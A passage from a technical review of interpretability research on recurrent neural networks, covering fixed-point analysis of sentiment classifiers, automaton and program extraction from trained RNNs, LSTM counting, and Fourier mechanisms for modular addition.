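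In the LSTM, the products of positive and negative words with the slowest mode's left eigenvector had opposite signs, while those of neutral words were near zero. The right eigenvector pointed along the curve of fixed points. The LSTM therefore keeps a running score that rises with positive words and falls with negative ones, and the final score determines its answer. The same pattern appeared in almost all the networks, though a plain RNN trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

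Counting positive and negative words is also what a bag-of-words classifier does. It gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, ignoring word order. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report these test accuracies, in per cent:

| | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Plain RNN | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| UGRNN | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
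| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

On IMDB the bag-of-words classifier beats all four networks, although the LSTM is about two points ahead in a later table by two of the same researchers. Since such a simple model does so well, it is not very surprising that an LSTM trained on the same task has a simple explanation. We can't infer that an LSTM trained to predict text would have one too.

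The researchers stated an algorithm, matched it to the fixed points and eigenvectors, and confirmed several of its predictions. They did not move the state along the line to check that the classification changed, so their evidence falls just short of establishing a mechanism.

### An approximate form of the ISAN's split

The linear approximation also divides the output among the words. Near a fixed point $h^*$, the update is

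$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1}-h^*) + K x_t,$$

where J is the Jacobian for the old state and K is the Jacobian for the input. There is no squashing function left between the steps, so the update multiplies out as it did for the ISAN. If the network starts at $h^*$ and reads T words, its logit is

$$l_T \approx w^\top h^* + d + \sum_{s=1}^{T} w^\top J^{\,T-s} K x_s.$$

Each word has its own term, as in the exact split that Foerster and colleagues used. But here every later word applies the same J to the earlier contributions, whereas in the ISAN each symbol applies its own matrix. The approximation therefore has the same limitation as the single-matrix network that Foerster and colleagues trained, which predicted text much worse than the ISAN did.

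To measure the approximation's error, Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed the next state at each step twice, once with the LSTM's own equations and once with the linear approximation at the nearest fixed point. The two results differed by about 10 per cent. When they ran the approximation for many steps without correcting it, the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged. The linearised LSTM was a much worse classifier than the original.

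A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM. The task therefore allows a good linear solution, so the poor result probably comes from errors in approximating this particular LSTM. The approximation can indicate which words mattered, but its terms don't add up to the LSTM's actual output, whereas the ISAN's terms add up to its own.

### How a GRU processes "not bad"

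With a single matrix J, the approximation gives "bad" the same contribution whether or not "not" comes before it. The gated networks' lead on Yelp suggested that they could do more than this. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo investigated this in a GRU in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020). When they shuffled the words of each test review, the GRU's accuracy fell by about 4 per cent, to near the bag-of-words level, so it was using word order.

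They first trained a GRU on an invented language with known rules. Most of its words have a value from −2 to 2. "Extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. The network has to report the running total after each word. For "good, extremely, bad, not, the, good", where "good" is worth 1 and "bad" is worth −1, the totals are 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 and −2.

In the trained network, ordinary words moved the state along a line attractor, but the two modifiers moved it off the line, where the network responded differently to the words that followed. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and for four steps after "not", which matches the rules of the language. When the researchers removed one mode from the state, "extremely" no longer affected the next word. Removing a pair of modes eliminated the effect of "not" in the same way.

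Nobody had labelled the modifiers in real reviews, so the researchers measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian, the matrix K above. A large change means the network will treat the next word differently. The words above their threshold included "not", "never" and "definitely", but also less obvious words such as "two" and "poisoning".

Two directions accounted for 96.2 per cent of the variance in the states that these words produced, and negators and intensifiers lay on opposite sides. After a modifier, the state returned to the line with average time constants of 2.6 tokens in one direction and 4.3 in the other. The displacement in the slower direction therefore falls to about 39 per cent of its initial size four words after "not".

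To test this explanation, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the modifier directions from the hidden state at every step. The GRU still added up the values of the words, but it no longer responded to modifiers, and its accuracy fell to the level it reaches on shuffled text. Removing random directions made almost no difference. Their explanation of negation and emphasis therefore describes a mechanism that the GRU uses.

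They also found that the GRU gives extra weight to the beginning of a review. Training had moved the starting state off the line, to a position that acts like an intensifier. Removing that displacement changed the accuracy by only 0.17 points, or 68 test reviews. Words near the end also count for more, because part of each word's effect fades over the following 50 tokens or so. When the researchers added 50 blank tokens to every review to let this part fade, the GRU made 20 more errors on the test set.

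The modifier directions lay outside the two main PCA directions and were much faster than the slow mode the 2019 study focused on. An analyst who kept only the slowest modes, or those with the most variance, would have discarded the part of the network that handles "not bad". PCA measures how much a state varies, which can be a poor guide to how much that variation affects the output.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then added what they had learned to a bag-of-words classifier. They gave it 400 modifier words whose effects fade with time, and separate adjustments for the beginning and end of a review. On Yelp, its accuracy rose from 93.57 to 95.63 per cent. The GRU scored 95.84 per cent, so the additions closed about 90 per cent of the gap between the original classifier and the GRU.

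This is good evidence that they had found most of what makes the GRU better, but it is not a full account. They trained the new classifier on the reviews instead of deriving it from the GRU's weights, and two classifiers with similar accuracy can make different errors. The new classifier is also large, with six weights for each of the 90,000 words in its vocabulary, or about 540,000 parameters, though each one has a clear meaning.

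The LSTM handled modifiers in much the same way. The plain RNN had no clear modifier directions and hardly responded to modifiers. A plain RNN could in principle use the same mechanism, so the researchers suspect that it failed to learn it because plain RNNs are hard to train. In this case the gated networks had an additional mechanism for an analyst to explain, but that mechanism was also orderly.

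### Triangles, planes and squares

With more than two classes, a single running score is not enough. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* that a network sorting news articles into three classes used mainly two dimensions, although they had expected three. Its fixed points filled an approximate triangle with one class at each corner.

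This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Scores of 5, 3 and 2 give the same probabilities as scores of 7, 5 and 4, so the network needs to track only two differences. In general, N exclusive classes need N − 1 dimensions. Four classes of news gave a tetrahedron, which is three-dimensional. On invented languages with up to ten classes, N − 1 dimensions accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variance.

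Networks that predicted one to five stars on Yelp represented the ratings in a plane, with more than 98 per cent of the variance in two dimensions, although the natural order of the ratings might suggest a line. One dimension roughly measured whether a word was good or bad, and the other how strong it was. As a result, one "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars.

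If a text can have several labels at once, the total evidence matters as well as the differences. A network that tagged texts for two emotions, admiration and approval, had fixed points spread over two dimensions. In an artificial version of the task, the fixed points formed a square. With real data, they matched this pattern only after Aitken and colleagues balanced the number of examples for each combination of labels.

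They could often predict the number of dimensions from the training data. They counted how often each word appeared in each class, then used latent semantic analysis to find how many dimensions are needed to describe that table of counts well. But a strong penalty on large weights during training reduced the number of dimensions in the network, and a weak one could increase it, so word counts alone don't determine a network's geometry.

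Like the 2019 study, this one matches an algorithm to the parts of a network without testing the match by intervention. It covers LSTMs, GRUs and UGRNNs, which behaved alike. Sussillo and Maheswaranathan co-wrote all three text studies, so this evidence comes largely from one group. Aitken and colleagues point out that adding up evidence alone can't solve language modelling or translation.

### Training the linear approximation with the network

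In the standard method, the analyst has to decide which fixed point to use for each state. The nearest one is the usual choice, but nothing shows that it is the right one. Smith and colleagues avoid this decision by training a linear approximation together with the RNN. The approximation has its own state a and follows the rule

$$a_t - e_t = J(e_t)\,(a_{t-1}-e_t) + K(e_t)\,(u_t - u^*), \qquad e_t = E(a_{t-1}).$$

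Here $u$ is the input and $u^*$ is a reference input, such as zero. $E$ is a small neural network that takes the current state and outputs a point $e$ around which to linearise. $J$ and $K$ are the RNN's Jacobians at that point. Training rewards both systems for solving the task and penalises them if $e$ is far from being a fixed point or if $a$ differs from the RNN's hidden state.

One test was a memory task similar to one that Sussillo and Barak had used. A GRU with 100 units receives signals on three channels and has to remember whether the last signal on each was +1 or −1. The new linear system's error when run through a whole trial was much smaller than the standard method's error when predicting a single step from the correct state.

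However, the additional training changed the GRU. An ordinary GRU solved the task with stable fixed points at the eight corners of a cube, one for each combination of memories, and unstable points between them. In the GRU trained with the linear system, the eight corner points were only marginally stable, with some eigenvalues very close to 1. The same change occurred when the researchers started from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU. The description was therefore accurate for the new network but could mislead someone who wanted to understand the original.

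The extra training hardly changed the solution on a second task, in which a plain RNN with 128 units had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, depending on the context. With or without that training, the network stored the total along a line attractor, using one line for each context. The relevant signal projected strongly onto the left eigenvector, while the other hardly projected onto it at all.

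The method falls between analysis after training and interpretability by design. It makes a network easier to approximate, but E is a nonlinear network with two layers as wide as the RNN's hidden state, so part of the explanation is itself unexplained. Smith and colleagues matched the eigenvectors to the inputs that each memory state accepts or ignores, but they did not test this by altering the state, so the analysis doesn't establish a mechanism in the strict sense. The analysis also doesn't predict the network's errors from its weights.

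### When the fixed point explains little

A network can also compute far from any fixed point. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, studied plain ReLU networks that had learned to imitate hidden Markov models, which switch at random between hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. In their simplest example, the model has two states and a 5 per cent chance of switching at each step, so it stays in each state for 20 steps on average. One state nearly always produces the first of three symbols, and the other nearly always the third.

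The main networks had 150 units and received 100 random numbers at every step. Training compared the distribution of their output sequences with that of the hidden Markov model. Without input, every trajectory went to the same fixed point, so the hidden states did not each have their own stable fixed point, unlike the combinations of bits in the memory network.

With the random input switched on, the state moved round a closed orbit instead. The orbit had one slow region for each main output, and the state moved rapidly between these regions. Torre and colleagues therefore mapped how long the state stayed in each part of the orbit and how sensitive it was to noise there. Within a slow region, different noise sent the state along different paths. After passing through a zone at the region's edge, the state moved almost deterministically to the next slow region.

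They traced these jumps to individual units. Two groups of three units, which they called kick neurons, were off while the state lingered and came on as it left, one group for each direction. These are ReLU units close to their threshold, so a little noise could switch them on. Two larger populations, about 70 units in total, accumulated the noise, and each excited one group of kick neurons and inhibited the other.

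Silencing the kick neurons trapped the state in its current region, as did removing the noise from the population that drives them. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the next region. The switching continued when the researchers altered other units as a control. These interventions tested the mechanism, which describes the network down to particular units and connections. The account is incomplete, because the researchers ran the networks to measure how well they reproduced the output statistics.

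Networks trained on hidden Markov models with more connections between states used several such orbits, each linking a pair of slow regions. In these networks, the fixed point without input was a poor guide to behaviour with input. The sentiment networks were easier to analyse this way because their states stayed close to fixed points while processing text.

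## Extracting automata and programs from trained recurrent networks

The networks that Torre and colleagues studied moved between a few slow regions, much as a machine with a few states would. Other researchers look for such a machine directly and write it out as a diagram or a program. Anyone can then easily check the explanation by running the machine on new strings and comparing its outputs with the network's.

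### Why clusters of hidden states can form an automaton

A finite automaton that checks whether a string contains an even number of a's needs only two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even". Each "a" moves it to the other state, each "b" leaves it where it is, and it accepts the string if it finishes in "even". On "abaa" it passes through odd, odd, even and odd, so it rejects the string.

An RNN that has learned this task may have a slightly different hidden state after every string. But if the hidden states form two clusters, one for strings with an even number of "a"s and one for strings with an odd number, and if an "a" always moves the network to the other cluster while a "b" never does, the analyst can treat the clusters as the automaton's two states. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a stricter version of this idea and merges strings that lead to the same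 hidden state, since any continuation must then have the same effect after either string.

Clustering fails if small differences within a cluster grow, as they did in Kolen's chaotic network. In 1996, Casey proved that this can't happen in a network that has robustly learned a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise). According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), his proof shows that such a network must organise its states to match the automaton. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) states that plain RNNs with finite precision recognise exactly the regular languages.

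These theorems don't help an analyst find the clusters. The number of boxes in the method Giles and colleagues used grows exponentially with the number of units. For a network of 50 units, splitting each unit's range in two gives 2^50 boxes, about a quadrillion. Standard clustering algorithms avoid this growth, but the analyst has to choose the number of clusters beforehand. With both methods, the partition stays fixed even if one of its parts mixes states that behave differently.

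### Learning an automaton from the network's answers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, let the partition change during the extraction. They built on L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for constructing an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

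Membership queries are easy, because the analyst can run the network on the string and record whether it accepts. Take a network that accepts strings with two a's in a row. It rejects the empty string, "a" and "b", so L* first proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything. The string "aa" is a counterexample. L* then records what happens when an extra "a" follows each string:

| String | Accepted? | Accepted with an extra "a"? |
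|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no |
| a | no | yes |
| aa | yes | yes |
| b, ab | no | no |
| aaa, aab | yes | yes |

The table contains three different patterns, so the automaton needs three states. The last two rows supply the missing arrows. For example, "ab" has the same pattern as the empty string, so a "b" after a single "a" returns the automaton to its start state. This is the three-state machine we wrote as matrices earlier.

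Equivalence queries are much harder, and for some networks no algorithm can always answer them. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by dividing the hidden states into cells, starting with one cell that contains them all. They then run the network and the proposed automaton on the same strings, shortest first. Each string takes the network to one cell and the automaton to one state.

If the network and the automaton classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to refine the automaton. A conflict can also arise when two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the automaton. L* always builds the smallest automaton that fits its data, so some ending must distinguish those two states. The method adds this ending to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network and the automaton classify either extended string differently, that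 string is a counterexample. If their classifications match for both, the automaton correctly separates the original strings, and the method splits the cell.

In the example, the empty string and "a" begin in the same cell but lead to different states of the three-state automaton. Appending "a" to each gives "a" and "aa". The network rejects "a" and accepts "aa", as the automaton predicts, so the cell was too coarse.

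A support vector machine, a standard classifier, draws the boundary for each split. Most splits add only one cell, so the method can handle networks with hundreds of units. The first split can create about a thousand cells, because with a very coarse partition the method might accept a small, wrong automaton.

Every counterexample is genuine because the network itself classified the string. But the search can miss a counterexample, so an accepted automaton may still differ from the network.

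### Errors behind perfect test scores

Weiss and colleagues first tried the Tomita grammars, a common benchmark of seven small languages. The method recovered the correct automaton from all seven GRUs in under two seconds each. They then trained 54 LSTMs and GRUs with 50 to 500 units per layer on random languages whose automata had five or ten states. They report recovering the exact language in 36 cases. But 22 of the 54 runs reached the 30-second limit, so the method must have stopped before it finished checking at least four of the 36 automata. In one LSTM experiment, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

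By comparison, splitting each unit's range into two halves did not produce a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds for the GRUs trained on ten-state languages. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

The method was also good at finding errors. The three networks below had each scored 100 per cent on at least 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings:

| Network | Language it should recognise | String it wrongly accepts | Largest automaton reported |
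|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Simple email addresses | 25.net | 134 states |
| LSTM | Letters with the digits 1 to 5 in order | aca11 | 118 states |
| GRU | Simple lists in the JSON data format | [S, | 441 states |

The language in the second row needs only seven states, and L* proposed the correct automaton for it after 9.5 seconds. That automaton describes the task correctly but not the network. About 85 seconds later, the method found that the LSTM accepts "aca11", which lacks four of the five digits. The final 118-state automaton agreed with the network on the whole training set and on more than 99.9 per cent of random strings at every length tested. It therefore reproduces errors that an automaton for the intended language, like the one Giles and colleagues extracted, would miss.

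Extraction from the email network failed. The 134-state automaton was hardly better than chance on the training strings, and the next refinement timed out. Even so, the counterexamples revealed a fault that the test set had missed. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexamples other than the one the researchers had supplied.

An automaton of this kind describes behaviour. L* builds it entirely from the network's outputs, and the hidden states only guide the search for counterexamples. Two networks that give the same outputs have the same smallest automaton, even if one stores "odd" in a single unit and the other spreads it over a hundred. The automaton may predict errors as well as a full account would, but it doesn't explain how the weights cause them. To establish a mechanism, an analyst would have to find the direction in the hidden state that separates "odd" from "even", shift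 the state along it, and check that the output changes.

### Why LSTMs can count and GRUs struggle

Weiss and colleagues also trained a GRU and an LSTM to recognise balanced brackets. No finite automaton can do this for every nesting depth, because it would need a separate state for each depth. L* therefore produced a series of automata, each correct to a greater depth than the last, and reached a depth of eight within 400 seconds. When random sampling replaced the cells, it reached a depth of only two for the GRU and three for the LSTM. A person who saw the series of automata would guess that a counter described the networks better.

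A counter machine is a finite automaton with one or more whole-number counters. It can raise or lower a counter by one, reset it, and check whether it is zero. The standard example is the language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A machine with three states and one counter can recognise it. The states track whether the string is still on a's, has moved on to b's, or has a letter out of order. The counter goes up with each "a" and down with each "b", and must finish at zero.

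Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, show that an LSTM can implement such a counter in one memory cell. If the input and forget gates are both 1 and the candidate is 1 or −1, the cell's update becomes

$$c_t = c_{t-1} \pm 1.$$

These settings are easy to maintain, because a large incoming sum pushes a gate or a candidate toward the end of its range. For example, an incoming sum of 10 gives a gate value of 0.99995. The output tanh(c) is zero exactly when the count is zero, so the gates can respond to an empty counter at the next step.

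A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and a candidate, both between −1 and 1. Storing a count of up to 1,000 in one unit would therefore mean spacing the values about 0.002 apart on average. The gates would also have to hold precise intermediate values instead of staying near 0 or 1. A GRU can learn to count up to some limit but is unlikely to generalise far beyond it. A plain tanh RNN has the same problem. A ReLU RNN can count without limit by using one unit for increases and another for decreases.

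The trained networks' behaviour matched this prediction. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten units, on strings with up to 100 a's and 100 b's. The LSTM generalised well up to 256 of each. The GRU began to accept strings with one "b" too many at 39 a's, well inside its training range. On 1,000 test strings that were correct or nearly correct, the LSTM scored 100 per cent and the GRU 87. The LSTM's count was clearly visible in its cell values, whereas the GRU's activity was hard to interpret. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) likewise found that trained LSTMs can solve counting tasks that are beyond finite automata.

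The LSTM eventually failed because its gates were not quite at their limits, so the steps up and down differed slightly. A mismatch of 0.002 would add up to about half a count after 256 pairs. Predicting the errors therefore requires knowing the actual step sizes, which an ideal counter machine leaves out.

*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) generalises the distinction to saturated networks, which result from multiplying all the weights by an ever larger number until every gate is fully open or fully closed. The number of states that a saturated GRU or plain RNN can reach has a fixed limit, however long the input, while in a saturated LSTM it can keep growing with the input's length.

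They also prove that an LSTM can compute something that no weighted automaton can. The function is the number of a's minus the number of b's, with zero in place of any negative result. For strings of a's followed by b's, it gives

| Beginning | No b's follow | b follows | bb follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| aaa | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A weighted automaton with m states represents each beginning as a list of m numbers and each ending as another, and its output is the dot product of the two lists. A table of its outputs therefore has rank at most m. The table above has rank 3, and the rank keeps growing as the table gets larger, so no fixed number of states is enough.

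An ISAN's logits are the outputs of weighted automata, so no ISAN can have this function as a logit. The LSTM computes it by closing its input gate when the count is zero and the next symbol is "b". It can do this because the gate depends on the hidden state, but that dependence also makes it hard to divide credit between inputs. With the update h → 2h + x, however, an ISAN can read a binary number of any length and store its value, which an LSTM can't do because its cell can grow by at most 1 at each step.

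For an LSTM that counts, a counter machine is a better target for extraction than a finite automaton. A finite automaton needs 514 states to match as many as 256 a's with an equal number of b's, while a counter machine needs three states and a counter. Having a separate state for every possible count would also hide the simple rule that the two counts must be equal.

### From hidden states to Python code

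A program can express both states and counters. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which automatically converts a trained RNN into Python code. They used networks of the form

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t),$$

where f and g are small feed-forward networks with ReLUs between their layers. These RNNs have no gates, so the results are not evidence about LSTMs or GRUs.

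MIPS has four stages:

1. Search for the smallest network that performs the task with perfect accuracy on a test batch.
2. Simplify its weights. If f is affine, MIPS can change the coordinates of the hidden state freely, as in an ISAN. It chooses coordinates that make the recurrent matrix as nearly diagonal as possible, then rounds weights that lie within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Convert the hidden states into bits or whole numbers. If they form four clusters, for example, MIPS treats them as two bits. If a hidden value takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, and MIPS can relabel the values as 1, 2, 4 and 5.
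4. List what f and g do to these discrete values, and search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the lists. This search is called symbolic regression.

One network learned to add two binary numbers, starting from the lowest digit. Its hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS identified as the four combinations of an output bit and a carry bit. The extracted program follows the usual method of binary addition. It adds the two new digits to the carry, outputs 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is more than 1. To add 3 and 1, it reads the pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0) and outputs 0, 0 and 1, which is 4 with the lowest digit first. Michaud and colleagues translated the program by hand into a language for formal verification and proved it correct for all pairs of ten-bit numbers. The proof covers only the program, so the evidence that the network does the same still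 comes from tests.

Some programs store numbers in an odd form learned in training. The one that adds the last two numbers stores 99 minus the latest number instead of the number itself. After reading 5, it stores 94. If the next number is 7, it calculates 7 − 94 + 99 = 12. The programs for longer sums are also correct, but they mix several such stored values and are much harder to read.

### What MIPS could and could not solve

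Michaud and colleagues report that MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and the total matches their task-by-task results. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model of the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The researchers had discarded tasks that their RNNs failed to learn perfectly, so the score measures how often MIPS could extract a program from a network that had learned its task.

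MIPS solved 22 of the 24 tasks in which the state update f was affine, but only 10 of the 38 in which it was nonlinear. These counts assume that the paper's list of architectures has the columns for f and g swapped, which appears to be the case because it gives an affine f for tasks whose programs need a nonlinear update. The result supports the idea that affine updates are easier to reverse-engineer. However, it is weak evidence about architecture because the search used an affine f wherever one was sufficient, and those tasks were probably simpler.

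Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise and nonlinearity distorted the grid of hidden states, so MIPS assigned a few wrong whole numbers and no simple formula fitted the list. This happened with the difference between two absolute values. Other networks stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS can't represent. It failed for this reason on tasks that ask for the most frequent number so far. MIPS also found a program for running sums modulo 3 but not for modulo 4 to 8. (Researchers have analysed networks that do modular addition by hand.)

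MIPS comes closer than L* to describing the network's mechanism, because it ties each variable in the program to a quantity in the hidden state. When f and g are affine and their weights all round to whole numbers, the program is the network's own arithmetic in new coordinates, so it is close to a full account. When f is nonlinear, the program reproduces f's effect on the hidden states but does not show how the ReLUs inside f produce it.

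Later work has extended program extraction to transformers. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a purpose-built "Discrete Transformer", on tasks that include several from the MIPS benchmark. With one layer and one attention head, extraction produced a valid program for adding the last two numbers in all three training runs, but in none for simulating a spring. With two heads, it also produced a valid spring program in all three. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) uses a language model to write Python programs that imitate attention heads in ordinary transformers. Some heads could be replaced by these programs without substantially changing the model's behaviour. Replacing heads is a stronger test than comparing outputs alone.

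*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* changes the architecture and training of RNNs to make extraction easier, so it is another case of interpretability by design.

### Why natural language is harder

These methods work best when a network gives yes-or-no answers, reads a small alphabet and has few states that behave differently. A network trained on natural language may meet none of these conditions. L* has to test every possible next symbol for each state it finds. With 1,000 states and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, its table would have about ten million rows, and each entry would require a run of the network. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) partly addresses this with automata that can handle very large or even infinite alphabets. But alphabet size isn't the only obstacle, since extraction also failed on the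 email LSTM, which read only 38 different characters.

A language model outputs a set of probabilities, which may differ slightly after every text. An exact automaton would then need a separate state for each text. The analyst can ignore small differences, but too large a tolerance merges texts that lead to different outputs later on. Probabilistic and weighted automata suit such output better, and Slimi and colleagues cite several methods that extract them by clustering.

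A finite automaton can be a poor description of a network even when the network's mechanism is simple. The sentiment LSTMs that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed stored a running score as a position along a line. Suppose an analyst divides a score from −1 to 1 into 20 states, each 0.1 wide, and represents each state by its midpoint. Adding 0.03 to a midpoint isn't enough to reach the next state, so ten words that each add 0.03 leave the automaton in its starting state, although the network's score has risen by 0.3. More states would reduce the error, but a program with one continuous variable would describe the network better.

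## Tracing computations in the weights of gated networks

An extracted automaton does not explain how a gated network's weights produce its behaviour. To explain that, an analyst has to follow specific numbers through specific gates. Researchers have attempted this for modular addition, English subject-verb agreement and planning in a puzzle game.

### Addition as rotation

In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 20 gives 7. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that earlier studies found that neural networks trained on such sums place each number on a circle and add by rotating.

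A clock face shows how this works. To calculate 8 + 7 modulo 12, turn by 30 degrees for each hour. The 8 gives 240 degrees and the 7 gives 210. The total of 450 degrees is a full turn plus 90, which is the position of 3. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. A second circle, on which each hour is a turn of 150 degrees, separates them:

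| Possible answer | 30 degrees per hour | 150 degrees per hour | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With both circles, the correct answer leads by 1 instead of 0.13. Each circle has its own frequency, which sets how far one unit turns it. If ω is that angle, the score for answer c is

$$\cos\omega(a+b-c) = \cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega c + \sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega c.$$

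A readout can do this step with fixed weights, since cos ωc and sin ωc don't depend on the input. But the network first has to compute

$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b$$

and a similar expression for the sine. These expressions multiply a quantity from the first number by a quantity from the second. An ISAN can do this with its matrices, because the matrix for b can rotate the whole hidden state by ωb. A network that only adds each input to its state needs a nonlinearity.

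Squaring would give the product of x and y exactly, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. ReLUs can approximate it. Two ReLUs make an absolute value, and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/2 has the size of the smaller input and the sign of the product. For 0.5 and 0.8 this gives 0.5, while the true product is 0.4. A network can reduce such errors by combining many units with different phases (starting angles). *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds that in feedforward ReLU networks, each unit's output phase is the sum of its two input phases. The terms for a + b then reinforce each other across units, while unwanted terms tend to cancel.

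### An LSTM-like cell that hardly uses its gates

Two researchers claimed in an online forum post to have fully reverse-engineered an LSTM trained on addition modulo 113. Unlike a standard LSTM, their cell has no working output gate, and its hidden state is ReLU(c), where c is the memory cell. It reads only two numbers, so it has to store the first for only one step. They trained it with 113 hidden units on 30 per cent of all pairs.

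They then replaced its parts one at a time. Neither a constant vector in place of the forget gate nor ones in place of the input gate reduced the accuracy. They could also remove the tanh from the candidate. The logits became

$$l = W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_a + v_b),$$

where the vector $u_a$ depends only on the first number and $v_b$ only on the second. This is an ordinary two-layer network without gates or memory. It was about 5 per cent less accurate than the original. The two tables of vectors were almost identical, and each column was a wave with one main frequency.

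The replacements are good evidence that the trained cell barely uses its gates. The rest of the explanation is much weaker, because its algebra leaves out the remaining ReLU. Without the ReLU, each logit is a number that depends only on a plus a number that depends only on b, and no such network can get every sum right. For any fixed a, the correct answer takes each of the 113 values once as b varies, and the same is true for any fixed b. This also holds for answers that are one too high, so the logits of the correct answers and the logits of these wrong answers have the same total over all pairs. The correct answers therefore can't all score higher than the wrong ones.

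*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for networks that must output an encoding of the sum exactly. The ReLU that the forum analysis ignored is therefore essential to the computation. The analysis also falls well short of full reverse-engineering, since the post ends by describing the learned algorithm as still largely empirical, with a separate coefficient for each of the 113 possible sums.

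### Six frequencies in a plain RNN

In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) studied the same task in an ungated tanh RNN with 256 units. The network reads the two numbers and an equals sign, then gives the answer. After training on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs, it answered the rest correctly.

Nearly all the activity, from the input vectors to the readout, used the same six frequencies. Each frequency needs a cosine and a sine, so the readout should need 12 dimensions, and Rangamani found that exactly 12 mattered. The recurrent matrix needed 32 dimensions. With only the other dimensions left in the weights, accuracy fell to 0.885 per cent, the same as guessing.

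Removing any single frequency from the readout left accuracy at 99.4 per cent or more. When Rangamani removed them cumulatively, accuracy was 100 per cent after two, 87.3 per cent after three, 28.3 per cent after four and 6.2 per cent after five. The network can lose some frequencies because all six together give the correct answer a wide lead. If they count equally, the correct answer has a cosine score of 6 and the best wrong answer about 2.9. With only one frequency, the lead would be 0.0015.

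Rangamani also checked that the final hidden state contains the cosine and sine of a + b, and the fits had relative errors between 0.3 and 1.7 per cent. He concluded that he had "a complete description" of how an RNN solves the task. The evidence establishes what the network computes, and removing these frequencies confirmed that its readout uses them. But he didn't show how the tanh units form the products. He found no one-to-one match between directions and frequencies in the input and recurrent weights, where removing one frequency also weakened others.

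Knowing a network's frequencies and phases isn't enough to predict its accuracy. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* describes idealised networks built from the phases of trained ones. Some of the idealised networks reached 95.8 per cent accuracy, although the trained networks that supplied their phases scored only 0.40 per cent. ARC's stricter standard for tiny networks would require explaining that difference from the weights.

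Both the forum study and Rangamani's used sums of only two numbers, which don't test whether a network can reuse its own result. Marchetti and colleagues show that reuse can save many hidden units in longer sums. With suitable power functions as nonlinearities, their formula gives a two-layer network 336 hidden units for adding two numbers modulo 113 and 315,392 for adding ten. They also construct an RNN that adds one number at a time and needs no more units for a longer sum. Its recurrent matrix combines only quantities with the same frequency. Their trained RNNs had approximately this structure, but they call this evidence partial. These networks have no gates either, so modular addition provides very little evidence about standard LSTMs.

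### How an LSTM remembers a singular subject

Subject-verb agreement requires an LSTM to remember more. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must agree with "boy", even though "cars" is closer. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) investigated how a standard LSTM handles this agreement. Other researchers had trained it on Wikipedia to predict the next word. It has two layers of 650 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

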